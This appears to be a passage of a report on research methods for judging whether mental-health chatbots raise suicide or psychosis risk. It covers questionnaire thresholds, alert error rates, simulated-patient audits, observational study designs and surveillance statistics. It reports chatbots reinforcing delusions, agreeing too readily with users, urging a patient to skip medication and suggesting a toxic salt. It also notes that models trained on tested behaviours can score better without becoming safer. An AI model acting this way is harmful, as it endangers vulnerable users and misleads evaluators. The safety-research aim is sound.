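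The Mental Elf describes the reverse pattern in a review of brief interventions. The interventions reduced suicidal thoughts after treatment but did not significantly reduce self-harm. Only four studies measured self-harm, and the reviewers had very low certainty in that result. The antidepressant trial results for ages 25 to 64, discussed in the previous section, are better evidence that suicidal thoughts and self-harm can diverge.

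### Symptom scores and the suicide question

Questionnaire scores vary from week to week even in people whose condition hasn't changed. Researchers therefore often count only reliable deterioration, meaning a worsening too large for measurement error to be a likely explanation. Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed the usual threshold in 1991:

threshold = 1.96 × SD × √[2(1 − r)]

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary between people. The questionnaire's reliability, r, is close to 1 if an unchanged person gets nearly the same score each time. For a depression scale with an SD of 5 points and an r of 0.84, the threshold is about 5.5 points, so a person's score has to worsen by at least six points to count.

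Even if nobody's condition changes, measurement error will push about 2.5% of people past the threshold for worsening. That would be seven or eight people in a group of 300, so the count means little unless it is compared with a control group's. That comparison is useful evidence because months of deeper depression are a harm in themselves. The count is a less certain proxy for suicide attempts, since a person can reach a crisis and attempt suicide between two surveys.

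The ninth item of the PHQ-9, on thoughts of death or self-harm, is closer to the harm that worries researchers most. *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death* (2016) linked 1.2 million questionnaires from 509,945 adult outpatients to health, insurance and death records. About 0.5% of patients who answered "not at all" attempted suicide within two years, compared with 3.5% of those who answered "nearly every day."

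The association is strong, but the item misses many people. People who had answered "not at all" made 39% of the attempts that occurred within 30 days of a questionnaire. Counting only the two answers that report the most frequent thoughts as a warning would have caught about 35% of attempts. The item also gives little indication of when an attempt might happen. Even among people who reported such thoughts nearly every day, only about 1 in 500 attempted suicide within a week.

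The PHQ-9 question about suicidal thoughts may miss more cases over longer periods. *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* followed US veterans and found that 71.6% of those who died by suicide had most recently answered "not at all." *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* found a similar share among adolescents who attempted suicide within a year. More direct questions, each used alone, did no better. Of the adolescents who attempted suicide, 78% had not reported serious suicidal thoughts in the past month, and 71% had not reported an earlier attempt.

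A trial needs to determine whether the chatbot changes the total number of suicide attempts, not predict which participants will make one. Suppose a chatbot moves 2% of its users from "not at all" to "nearly every day" on a survey item about suicidal thoughts. If their risk of an attempt rises to match their new answer, it increases by 3 percentage points over two years, and the chatbot causes about six extra attempts per 10,000 users. If the chatbot has only made them more candid, it causes no extra attempts. And if it encourages an impulsive attempt in someone who had no suicidal thoughts at the last survey, that person's answer may not change. Investigators should still compare how many people in each group give worse answers over time, but they can't convert the difference into a number of attempts.

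### Alerts and what clinicians find in them

Chat logs can capture distress between surveys, usually through automated alerts that a clinician then reviews. The number of alerts depends heavily on how developers configure the software.

In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, ten participants (8%) triggered an alert, and none needed a call. Five of the alerts were for possible self-harm, but none of those conversations contained suicidal thoughts. Users had, for example, mentioned death while discussing panic attacks or loved ones, or described feeling like a burden. The other alerts involved things like ordinary conflicts and hypothetical situations. The team had deliberately made the classifier very sensitive, and had excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks.

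The alert rate in the second phase of the Sona study was more than three times as high. The two studies differed in their participants, length and software, so this doesn't show that Sona is more dangerous. Neither alert rate has a comparable count from a control group, and the same is true of Therabot's staff interventions.

A low miss rate can also mislead. Insel's *Chatbot Safety* describes a company study of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a therapy chatbot made by Slingshot. A language model flagged 800 of them as high risk, and Ash's own classifier had already caught 456 of those. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and judged 80 to be high risk. Ash had given an appropriate crisis reply in all but three of the 80.

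Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, reports this as 3 in 800, or 0.38%, and finds it reassuring. But clinicians had judged 264 of the 800 not to be high risk. Among the 80 high-risk conversations that Ash's classifier missed, the failure rate was 3.8%. If 1% of the 19,200 conversations that the language model never flagged were also high risk, that would add 192, more than twice those 80. Insel acknowledges that the language model could have missed cases of self-harm or suicide. The company could limit this uncertainty by having clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If they read 300 and found none that were high risk, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the high-risk share of unflagged conversations at 1%.

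An alert must also lead to action to protect anyone. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small group that could not keep up with disturbing ChatGPT messages. Chakarian's (2026) *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* covers a report of a failure at a later step, notifying parents.

### Why most alerts can be false

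Most alerts for a rare problem can be false even if the software is very accurate. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning. A detector flags 95% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 200,000 users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs of suicidal planning | 285 | 15 | 300 |
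| Other users | 1,997 | 197,703 | 199,700 |
| Total | 2,282 | 197,718 | 200,000 |

There are seven false alarms for each true case. Treating every flag as real would put the share of users planning suicide at 1.14%, nearly eight times the true figure.

Researchers can correct the total if they know the detector's error rates, but small mistakes in those rates can change the corrected estimate substantially. If they assume a specificity of 99% when it is actually 98.9%, they will get an estimate of 0.26% instead of 0.15%.

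False alarms also make differences between groups harder to detect. Suppose a trial compares two chatbots, and one doubles the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, from 0.15% to 0.3%. The share of users the detector flags rises only from 1.14% to 1.28%. Detecting that increase takes about 94,500 people per group, compared with 15,700 if the detector made no errors. If clinicians read every flagged conversation and correctly remove the false alarms, about 16,500 people per group are enough, and the clinicians review only about 400 flagged users in total. They shouldn't know which chatbot each person used, although the style of the replies may reveal it.

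### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The 0.15% in this example is OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, though the groups overlap.

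OpenAI cautioned that these estimates could change materially as its methods improved and its users' behavior changed. It accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. The announcement doesn't give the detector's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above with OpenAI's figures.

Even a perfect count could not show whether ChatGPT makes people suicidal. The weekly share could rise simply because users became more open or because OpenAI broadened its definitions.

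OpenAI also estimated that a ChatGPT update had led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. In a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 91% of the new model's replies met the standards, up from 77% for the previous version. The 9% failure rate in this test can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million users with suicidal signs get a bad reply each week, because OpenAI chose the test conversations to provoke failures.

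It isn't always clear what counts as a failure. Clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. Two people who each rejected half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time.

### Simulated patients

Researchers can test how a chatbot responds to dangerous situations without exposing a real person in crisis to it. They write a profile of a user, and a language model or a human plays that user in a conversation with the chatbot. Clinicians or another language model then score the replies against a list of safe and unsafe behaviors.

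In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published an evaluation of more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of AI models. It scored the conversations for 14 behaviors. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through developer access, so they may have behaved differently in the public apps.

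The chatbots' remaining failures often came from treating a user's situation as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) reports that a model might urge someone to seek support and supply harmful material in the same reply. A test that gives full marks for mentioning a helpline would therefore miss the problem.

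Results also depend on what the simulated users do. *SAFE-Teen*, a November 2026 evaluation, uses scenarios written by clinicians and varies one part at a time: how much a teenager reveals, whether they accept an offer of help, or how they react when the chatbot refuses a request. Researchers can then test, for example, whether a chatbot that responds well to an open admission also asks a useful question when the teenager holds something back.

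*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combined five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six conversational aims to make 30 profiles, and tested them on nine chatbots. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, the most concerning behavior in the 810 conversations occurred with simulated psychosis and mania. The 810 conversations work out to three per profile for each chatbot. A chatbot that made no errors in three conversations could still have a true failure rate as high as 63% with that profile. The conversations also had at most ten turns, so they can't reveal a problem that develops over months.

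Simulated users may not behave like real patients. The paper describes its profiles as approximations for stress-testing chatbots that had not been calibrated against real patients. Transluce tried to make its simulated users more realistic by using anonymized patterns from real ChatGPT and Claude conversations, which OpenAI and Anthropic supplied. This should make their phrasing more realistic, but nobody knows whether they react to a bad reply as a person in crisis would.

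Automated scoring needs checking too. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) had licensed clinicians independently rate simulated conversations for comparison with a language model's ratings. The automated ratings were stable whichever model did the judging. Stability is necessary, but several models could miss the same problems, so the comparison with clinicians is the more important check.

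Even with human raters, the result depends on what they count. In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao (2025) played two young people in conversations with five chatbots in 2024. The chatbots got high-quality ratings on 89% of the items about avoiding harmful statements and misinformation, but on only 39% of those about monitoring and assessing risk. A chatbot can therefore avoid dangerous statements but fail to detect that a user is in danger. These percentages shouldn't be applied to current models because the products tested are now two years old.

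### How many failures injure someone

With careful checking, log reviews can estimate how often a chatbot fails in real use, and simulations can estimate how often it fails in chosen situations. Neither can show how often a failure injures someone. If N people in crisis use a chatbot, f is the share who get an unsafe reply and h is the chance that such a reply causes a suicide attempt, then:

attempts caused by unsafe replies = N × f × h

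If 10,000 people in crisis use a chatbot and 2% get an unsafe reply, 200 people are exposed. If 1 in 1,000 of those exposed attempts suicide because of the reply, the chatbot will cause about one attempt for every five such groups of 10,000 users, but if the risk is 1 in 20, it will cause about ten attempts per group. A better estimate of how often the chatbot gives unsafe replies doesn't narrow that range.

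Safe replies could also prevent attempts. If they prevented one attempt for every 500 of the other 9,800 people, there would be about 20 fewer attempts, and the chatbot could save lives despite its failures. But Insel notes that showing a crisis line has become standard even though few data support it. In the one study of uptake that Insel describes, about a third of users said they would follow through, and nobody verified how many did.

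People in deeper trouble probably raise harder subjects and so get more unsafe replies. This would bias an estimate of h based on comparing people who got unsafe replies with people who got safe ones. A randomized trial avoids this bias, but it measures the effect of the whole chatbot, not of its unsafe replies alone.

### Whether proxies are enough to compare versions

A developer may have only days to choose between two versions of a model, which is too short for a trial that measures suicide attempts. Simulations allow a direct comparison because the same simulated users can talk to both versions. Transluce argues that this control is impossible with real users, since no two people have the same conversation. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 4% to 2% takes about 1,140 simulated conversations per version, or somewhat more if the same few profiles appear repeatedly. If a new version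 encourages suicide more often than the old one, the developer should reject it without waiting for data on attempts.

A chatbot version with a lower failure rate may not cause less harm. If a new version cuts the failure rate in risky conversations from 2% to 1%, but users like it so much that they have three times as many of those conversations, the total number of failures rises by half. The new version could also make users more dependent on it, which a test of individual replies may not measure. And if developers train a model to do well on the tested behaviors, its score can improve more than its safety does.

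Proxies can justify blocking a chatbot version that does clearly worse on them, but they can't show that a version with a better score is safe. Large trials could make proxies more useful if investigators recorded symptom scores, clinician-confirmed alerts and suicide attempts in every randomized group. Investigators could eventually check whether the chatbots that improved a proxy also reduced suicide attempts. This would take many comparisons with enough attempts in each, and the result might not apply to a new model that fails in a different way.

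## Observational follow-up of people who use chatbots

In an observational study, researchers observe people without deciding who uses a chatbot. Hospitals already treat chatbot users who attempt suicide, and the chatbot companies have records of how much those people used their products. Such a study can follow hundreds of thousands of people for years, including the high-risk users whom trials tend to exclude. But people who choose to use a chatbot differ from those who don't, and a larger sample doesn't remove that difference.

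### Comparing people who start different treatments

A cohort study follows groups of people forward in time. To study a therapy chatbot, researchers could compare its new users with people who have just started something else for the same problem, such as a digital workbook. They would:

1. find people who start either treatment and had used neither in the past year;
2. record each person's age, diagnoses, earlier suicide attempts and other characteristics from before the start date;
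3. match or weight the two groups so that these characteristics are similar;
4. count suicide attempts in both groups from the first day, including among people who later stop.

A follow-up study should include only new users, because anyone the chatbot harmed in the first week may have quit, and a study of people who have used it for a year would miss them. The comparison group should consist of people who are also seeking help, since people who seek help are usually worse off than those who don't.

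At a rate of 2.5 hospital stays for suicide attempts per 1,000 person-years, two groups of 50,000 people would have about 250 such stays in a year if the chatbot did not affect risk. That is more than the 191 researchers need to detect a 50% increase in risk.

The main assumption is that, after adjustment, the two groups would have had the same rate of suicide attempts without the chatbot. This assumption often fails because health records don't show events such as a breakup last week. Suppose that 20% of people who start the chatbot are in an acute crisis, compared with 5% of those who start the workbook. If 5% of people in crisis and 0.5% of everyone else attempt suicide within three months, the rates will be 1.4% in the chatbot group and 0.7% in the workbook group, so a harmless chatbot will appear to almost double the risk.

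In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) simulated confounding with a treatment that had no effect but was more common among people already at risk. As the sample grew, the confidence interval narrowed around the wrong estimate of the treatment's effect.

### Starting with the people who were harmed

In a case-control study, researchers start with people who attempted suicide (the cases), choose similar people who didn't (the controls), and find out how many in each group had been using the chatbot. They need usage data for only a few thousand people, which helps if each person's chat history is hard to get.

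In *Sunshine, temperature and suicidal behaviour in patients treated with antidepressants*, researchers randomly drew ten controls for each patient who attempted or died by suicide within three months of starting treatment. The controls were patients still at risk in the same week of treatment, so the researchers compared someone who attempted suicide in week 10 with others who had reached week 10. A study of chatbot users could choose controls in the same way, then compare cases and controls by hours of use or model version.

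Imagine a study with 200 cases and 2,000 controls. Thirty of the cases (15%) had used a chatbot in the previous four weeks, compared with 200 of the controls (10%). The odds ratio is:

(30/170) / (200/1,800) ≈ 1.6

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.05 to 2.4, so the result is statistically significant. But the result is reliable only if the controls reflect how common chatbot use was in the population the cases came from, and if researchers detect use equally well in both groups. After a suicide attempt, relatives may search the person's phone and find chatbot use that would have been missed in a control. If 15% of the controls had also used a chatbot but researchers identified only about two thirds of them, this difference in detection would explain the whole association. Usage logs for both groups would solve the problem of unequal detection.

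### Comparing people with themselves

The self-controlled case series compares each person only with themselves. Researchers include only people who had the event and check whether it happened more often during a risk period, such as the first weeks of chatbot use, than during the rest of the person's observation time. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* credits the design to Farrington, who introduced it in 1995 to study vaccines.

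Comparing two periods in the same person's life cancels out the effect of anything about them that stays the same, even if nobody measured it. A difficult childhood or a long history of depression, for example, raises the risk in both periods. Age and season can change, so researchers adjust for them.

Suppose that researchers find 230 people who used a chatbot for four weeks during a particular year and survived a suicide attempt in that year. Thirty of the attempts happened in the four weeks of use and 200 in the other 48 weeks:

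weekly rate during use = 30/4 = 7.5

weekly rate at other times = 200/48 ≈ 4.2

rate ratio = 7.5/4.2 ≈ 1.8

The 95% confidence interval is about 1.2 to 2.6. If the attempts were unrelated to the chatbot, we would expect about 18 in those four weeks, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce 30.

### Crises that lead people to chatbots

Even if a rise in harm after people start using a chatbot isn't due to chance, the chatbot may not have caused it. People may start using a chatbot because something has gone badly wrong, which would raise their risk in those weeks anyway. A self-controlled study compares each person with themselves at other times, so it accounts for stable differences between people but not for a temporary crisis.

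Researchers can test for this by separating the weeks just before first use from the rest of the comparison time. The table shows two possible distributions of the 200 other attempts.

| Period | Attempts if a crisis came first | Per week | Attempts if no crisis is visible | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before first use | 28 | 7.0 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Four weeks of use | 30 | 7.5 | 30 | 7.5 |
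| Other 44 weeks | 172 | 3.9 | 184 | 4.2 |

In the crisis example, the rate had already risen before anyone opened the chatbot. Simply leaving out the four weeks before first use would make the result more misleading, raising the rate ratio for the weeks of use from 1.8 to 1.9. Researchers also have to report the rate in those four weeks. In the other example, the rate rises only once people start using the chatbot, which is much better evidence of harm.

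The right length for the window depends on the treatment. *Antidepressants and risk of postural hypotension* excludes the 90 days before the first prescription from the comparison period, because a doctor who has just diagnosed low blood pressure may avoid prescribing an antidepressant for a while. *Association between quetiapine use and self-harm outcomes* excludes the whole year before treatment, because clinicians may prescribe this antipsychotic in response to worsening mental health or self-harm.

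The choice of comparison period matters. In *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidal behaviour*, Lagerberg, Fazel and colleagues (2021) followed 538,577 Swedes who started SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. The rate of suicidal behavior peaked at 67.5 per 1,000 person-years in the month before treatment, then fell to 48.6 in the first month of treatment and 19.8 in the twelfth.

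The rate in the first month of treatment was 4.5 times as high as in the same people a year before treatment, but 38% lower than in the month just before treatment. The drugs therefore look very dangerous or protective depending on which period is used for comparison. Lagerberg and colleagues concluded that the drugs don't appear to increase the risk and may reduce it.

The data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with the drug increasing the risk. If the risk would have fallen by 60% on its own as the crisis passed, and the drug increased the remaining risk by half, the rate would still have been 40% lower than before treatment. This may be why the Swedish study found a similar pattern at all ages, while the pooled randomized trials found more suicidal behavior in people under 25 who took antidepressants. The trials are better evidence on this because both groups were recovering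 from similar crises.

The pre-exposure test will probably work less well for chatbots than for drugs. Someone who wants an antidepressant usually has to wait for an appointment, so the crisis appears in the records before the prescription does. A person can download a chatbot within minutes of a crisis starting. The weeks before first use would then look normal, and the chatbot would wrongly appear to have caused what followed. Researchers should analyse the data by day rather than by week where they can, and run the same analysis on people who started something else in a crisis, such as a digital workbook. If suicide attempts rise just as much after people start the workbook, the chatbot probably isn't the cause.

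### Why deaths need different methods

The standard self-controlled design assumes that the event doesn't stop a person from using the product later. Suicide violates this assumption. Someone who has died can't start using a chatbot, so all suicides among its users happen after first use. Comparing that time with the time before would therefore make any chatbot appear to increase the risk of suicide.

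The Swedish study has this problem to a small degree. Everyone in it lived long enough to start treatment, so the year before treatment contains only nonfatal attempts, while the year after includes 346 suicides. This makes the drugs look somewhat worse than they should.

One solution is a case-crossover study, which looks only backward from the death. *An Association between Initiation of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Suicide* describes one that compared how often people started an SSRI in the 28 days before they died with how often the same people did so in earlier periods. If 12 people in a chatbot study started using the chatbot in the last 28 days of their lives and six started in an earlier 28-day period, the odds ratio would be 12/6, or 2.

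That result could still reflect a crisis, or the growing popularity of chatbots. If twice as many people in the general population start using one each month as did a year ago, a harmless chatbot will give the same ratio of 2. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the change in use among similar people who didn't die. A cohort study can also include deaths, because it starts everyone's follow-up on the day they begin a treatment. *Safety of antidepressants in adults aged under 65* is a protocol that combines a cohort with a self-controlled analysis. This seems a sensible model for chatbots because the two methods tend to fail in different ways.

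### Testing the data every week

Regulators can look for harms before a study is finished. In the FDA's Sentinel system, insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format, run the agency's analyses and send back results. The CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink pioneered weekly testing of health records for vaccine side effects. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a 2025 review of 18 such vaccine studies, found that 56% tested the data weekly and 61% used some version of the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT.

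Each week, researchers add up the events that have occurred so far among users (O) and the number they would have expected without the product (E). If O is larger than E, the version of the test for such counts calculates:

LLR = O × ln(O/E) − (O − E)

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much better the data fit an increased risk than no increase. It is zero if O is no larger than E. The test raises an alarm when the LLR crosses a threshold that researchers fix in advance.

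Researchers choose that threshold to control false alarms. As Schuemie and colleagues explain, a computer can simulate a million surveillance programs for a product that causes no harm and record the highest log-likelihood ratio (LLR) each program reaches. The researchers then pick a threshold that only 5% of the programs cross, so the 5% chance of a false alarm covers all the planned looks at the data together.

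Suppose the threshold is 3.6 and we expect one suicide attempt a week among a chatbot's users. If the chatbot doubles the risk and the counts follow their averages, there will be 18 attempts after nine weeks and the LLR will be about 3.5. A week later, with 20 attempts against an expected ten, the LLR will be 3.9 and the alarm will go off. Detecting a 10% increase in risk in the same way would take about 14 years.

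The false-alarm limit holds only if the expected number is right. If these users would have made 1.5 attempts a week without the chatbot, a harmless chatbot will trigger the alarm in week 34. In data on the 2009 swine flu vaccine, correcting for this kind of bias made more difference than correcting for repeated looks at the data.

Schuemie and colleagues measured the bias with negative controls, which are outcomes that the product can't plausibly cause. They chose 93 for the vaccine, including a bruised toe. If vaccinated people appear to have more bruised toes, the comparison is flawed. The self-controlled design did well on this test, while comparisons with rates from the previous year varied widely. I expect the self-controlled design to do worse for chatbots, because people often put off a vaccine when they are ill but turn to a chatbot when they are in distress. Bruised toes wouldn't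 reveal that bias, because an emotional crisis doesn't cause them.

Changes in record-keeping can also mislead researchers. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink team tested its methods on whooping cough vaccines, the older type appeared to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, the opposite of what earlier trials had found. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* gives the most likely explanation as better data collection, which had increased the number of recorded seizures over time. If hospitals begin asking about chatbots after a well-publicized death, recorded chatbot harms will rise in the same way. Records also arrive late or change, and *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* warns that the usual methods assume data from earlier analyses stay the same.

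An alarm should therefore lead to closer study. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* tested the data monthly and ran further analyses whenever a result crossed the threshold. But two thirds of the studies in the 2025 review reported no further investigation of the signals they detected.

### Surveys, app data and Reddit posts

Nobody has yet run weekly surveillance of this kind for chatbots, and the observational studies so far mostly measure mood or well-being. One is *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), the survey of 20,847 people mentioned earlier. In it, 32% of people who used AI daily had at least moderate depression, compared with 26% of everyone else. The difference remained after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. The association appeared for personal use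 but not for work or school.

The survey questioned people only once, in spring 2025, so it can't show whether the depression or the AI use came first. Following people over time can help establish the order. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* cites research in which mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. This is some evidence that distress leads to heavy use, though it doesn't show that heavy use is harmless for everyone.

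Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Living with AI Companions*) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters and AI companions, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more intensively at the start tended to do so later, and heavier later use was associated with lower well-being and less time with other people. Use at the start was associated with later well-being only indirectly, through later use. The researchers measured later use and well-being in the same survey, so lower well-being could have caused the heavier use. The 743 people they didn't reach would include anyone who had died or was too ill to answer.

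The makers of Ash, the therapy chatbot from the previous section, followed 1,284 new users for four weeks in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026). They asked single questions about things like sleep and life satisfaction, and about inflated self-perception, which can be a sign of mania. The study had no comparison group, so any change could have happened without Ash. The follow-up totalled about 99 person-years, in which we would expect about one suicide attempt at the rate US adults report.

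*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a controlled comparison. The researchers identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika," a companion chatbot, and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were people who posted about general assistants such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about neither. After matching people on their earlier posts, the researchers calculated how much more the Replika users' language had changed than the comparison groups' had. For example, if posts with signs of suicidal thoughts rose from 1% to 1.5% among Replika users and from 1% to 1.2% in a comparison group, the estimated effect would be 0.3 percentage points.

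Replika users' posts showed increases in language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The comparison assumes that Replika users and the comparison group would have changed equally without the chatbot. That assumption would fail if events such as breakups led people to Replika. The start date is also uncertain, because people may have used Replika for months before posting about it. As with chat logs, people may write more about suicidal thoughts because they have become more open. Yuan and colleagues argue that randomizing people to companion chatbots is neither practical nor ethical, but trials of therapy chatbots show that randomization is at least feasible for those products.

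### What hospital notes contain

Two studies have searched health records for chatbot harms. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for AI-related words in the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They then read the notes of the matching patients who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and found 28 (0.013% of the full group) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and to have set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy.

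Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients whose notes described neutral uses of AI, such as looking up recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. That is plausible, but clinicians may also ask more about recent changes in someone's life during a first episode. Twenty-four of the cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for agreeing too readily with users. That period makes up only about 57% of the study, but chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of it were also growing, which could help explain why so many cases fell within it.

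Clinicians recorded a problem in 0.013% of the 215,712 patients over more than three years. That isn't the risk of using a chatbot, because nobody knows how many of the patients used one, and clinicians probably missed or didn't write down many cases. Bergson and colleagues say their figure converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. I don't think the similarity means much, because OpenAI's estimate is based on a week of messages flagged by its software rather than years of clinicians' records.

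Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search in Denmark, where researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. They found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. They also found patients who used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for example to understand their symptoms. Recorded harms increased over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He nonetheless thinks the researchers are "only seeing the tip of the iceberg." Neither study had a comparison that could show whether chatbots caused the harm.

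### Why the data are in separate places

A company can see when someone started using its chatbot, how long they talked, which model version replied and what they said. It usually can't see whether that person later went to a hospital or died. A health system can see those outcomes but rarely knows whether the patient used a chatbot. Insurance claims show when a patient collects an antidepressant, but using a free app doesn't generate a claim.

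Clinicians could fill part of the gap by asking patients about their chatbot use. Kahlon and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,200 psychologists in which 77% had treated patients who used AI for mental health support, but questions about AI are not yet standard when a patient starts care. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, collected this information for six months from patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital. Health systems could add fixed questions to their forms about which chatbot patients use, how often, and since when. They would have to ask everyone at routine visits, because asking only after a suicide attempt would create the same bias as searching only the cases' phones.

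*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Self-reports can't show what the chatbot said, so researchers would need both the conversations and the health records to check how often this happened and whether those adolescents later harmed themselves. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) report in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that no study has followed young people over time to see how general-purpose or companion chatbots affect their suicide risk.

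### Linking chat logs to health records

Lagerberg and colleagues could connect prescriptions, hospital visits and deaths because Swedish registers all use the same personal identification number, and Swedish law doesn't require consent for such studies. Chatbot companies don't normally have that number, and many users sign up with little more than an email address. A study elsewhere could link the data in four steps:

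1. Users agree to the study and give the details needed to find their health records.
2. The company and the health system each convert those details into a code, using the same secret key.
3. A separate organization matches the codes without seeing names or conversations.
4. Researchers analyze the combined data on a secure system and can take away only summary results.

Without the secret key, anyone with a list of names could run the names through the same formula and see which codes matched. For most of the designs above, the company would need to share only daily minutes of use, model versions and flagged messages. Researchers could request transcripts only for cases and a sample of controls.

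Matching errors make a harmful chatbot look safer than it is, and matching users to the wrong people can distort the estimate more than missing users does. Suppose that a tenth of a population uses a chatbot that doubles their risk. If researchers fail to identify 40% of the users and count them as non-users, the estimated risk ratio falls only from 2 to about 1.9. If 30% of the records they match to users belong to other people, it falls to about 1.7.

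Small studies already use parts of this approach. *Beyond Her* (2026) used random participant codes to link conversations with AI companions to repeated mood surveys. Participants in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) donated their chatbot histories, which the researchers stripped of identifying details and processed on a secure system. The paper warns that long histories can still reveal who someone is. Zuromski and colleagues suggest collecting conversations without a company's help by having participants either download and share their own or use a version of the chatbot that the researchers run. The second option is easier for participants, but they may behave differently on an unfamiliar interface.

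Larger studies will probably need cooperation from chatbot companies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) proposes that they share anonymized data on adverse events with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. The data would include borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, and companies would commit to publishing their safety experiments whatever the results. This would be an improvement, but a repository of troubling cases has no proper controls. Companies should add a random sample of other users from the same weeks, so that researchers can tell whether a pattern of use is more common before a crisis than among users in general.

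Regulators could require linkage to hospital and death records for products they authorize, much as the FDA's TEMPO pilot involves collecting data on digital health devices in ordinary use. For other chatbots, companies could ask for consent to linkage when people sign up, since asking later would miss anyone who had died or quit. If 5% of a million new users agreed, the cohort described earlier would have its 50,000 chatbot users. People who agree may be less distressed than those who refuse, so their rate of suicide attempts might not apply to all users. Researchers could still compare each person's risk before, during and after use.

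## Case reports and incident reporting systems

Linking chat logs to hospital records will take years, and researchers can only count harms they have thought of. The first sign of a new kind of harm often comes from a single case that a doctor writes up, a family sues over, or a user reports to a regulator. These reports can describe the harm and suggest how it happened, but they can't show how common it is.

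### What doctors have found in single patients

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose first psychotic episode barely improved after six weeks on an antipsychotic. A support worker learned that he spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah. It agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. A survey about mood or suicidal thoughts would not have picked this up, because the harm came from not taking his medication properly. Now that doctors have described this kind of harm, researchers can ask trial participants about it.

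*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) mentions a harm that was even harder to foresee: psychosis in someone who took sodium bromide, a toxic salt, at a chatbot's suggestion. The paper's own case is a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him, but also said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital. Pierre has seen a handful of such cases and prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis," according to UCSF's *"You're not crazy," the chatbot reassured the young woman* (2026).

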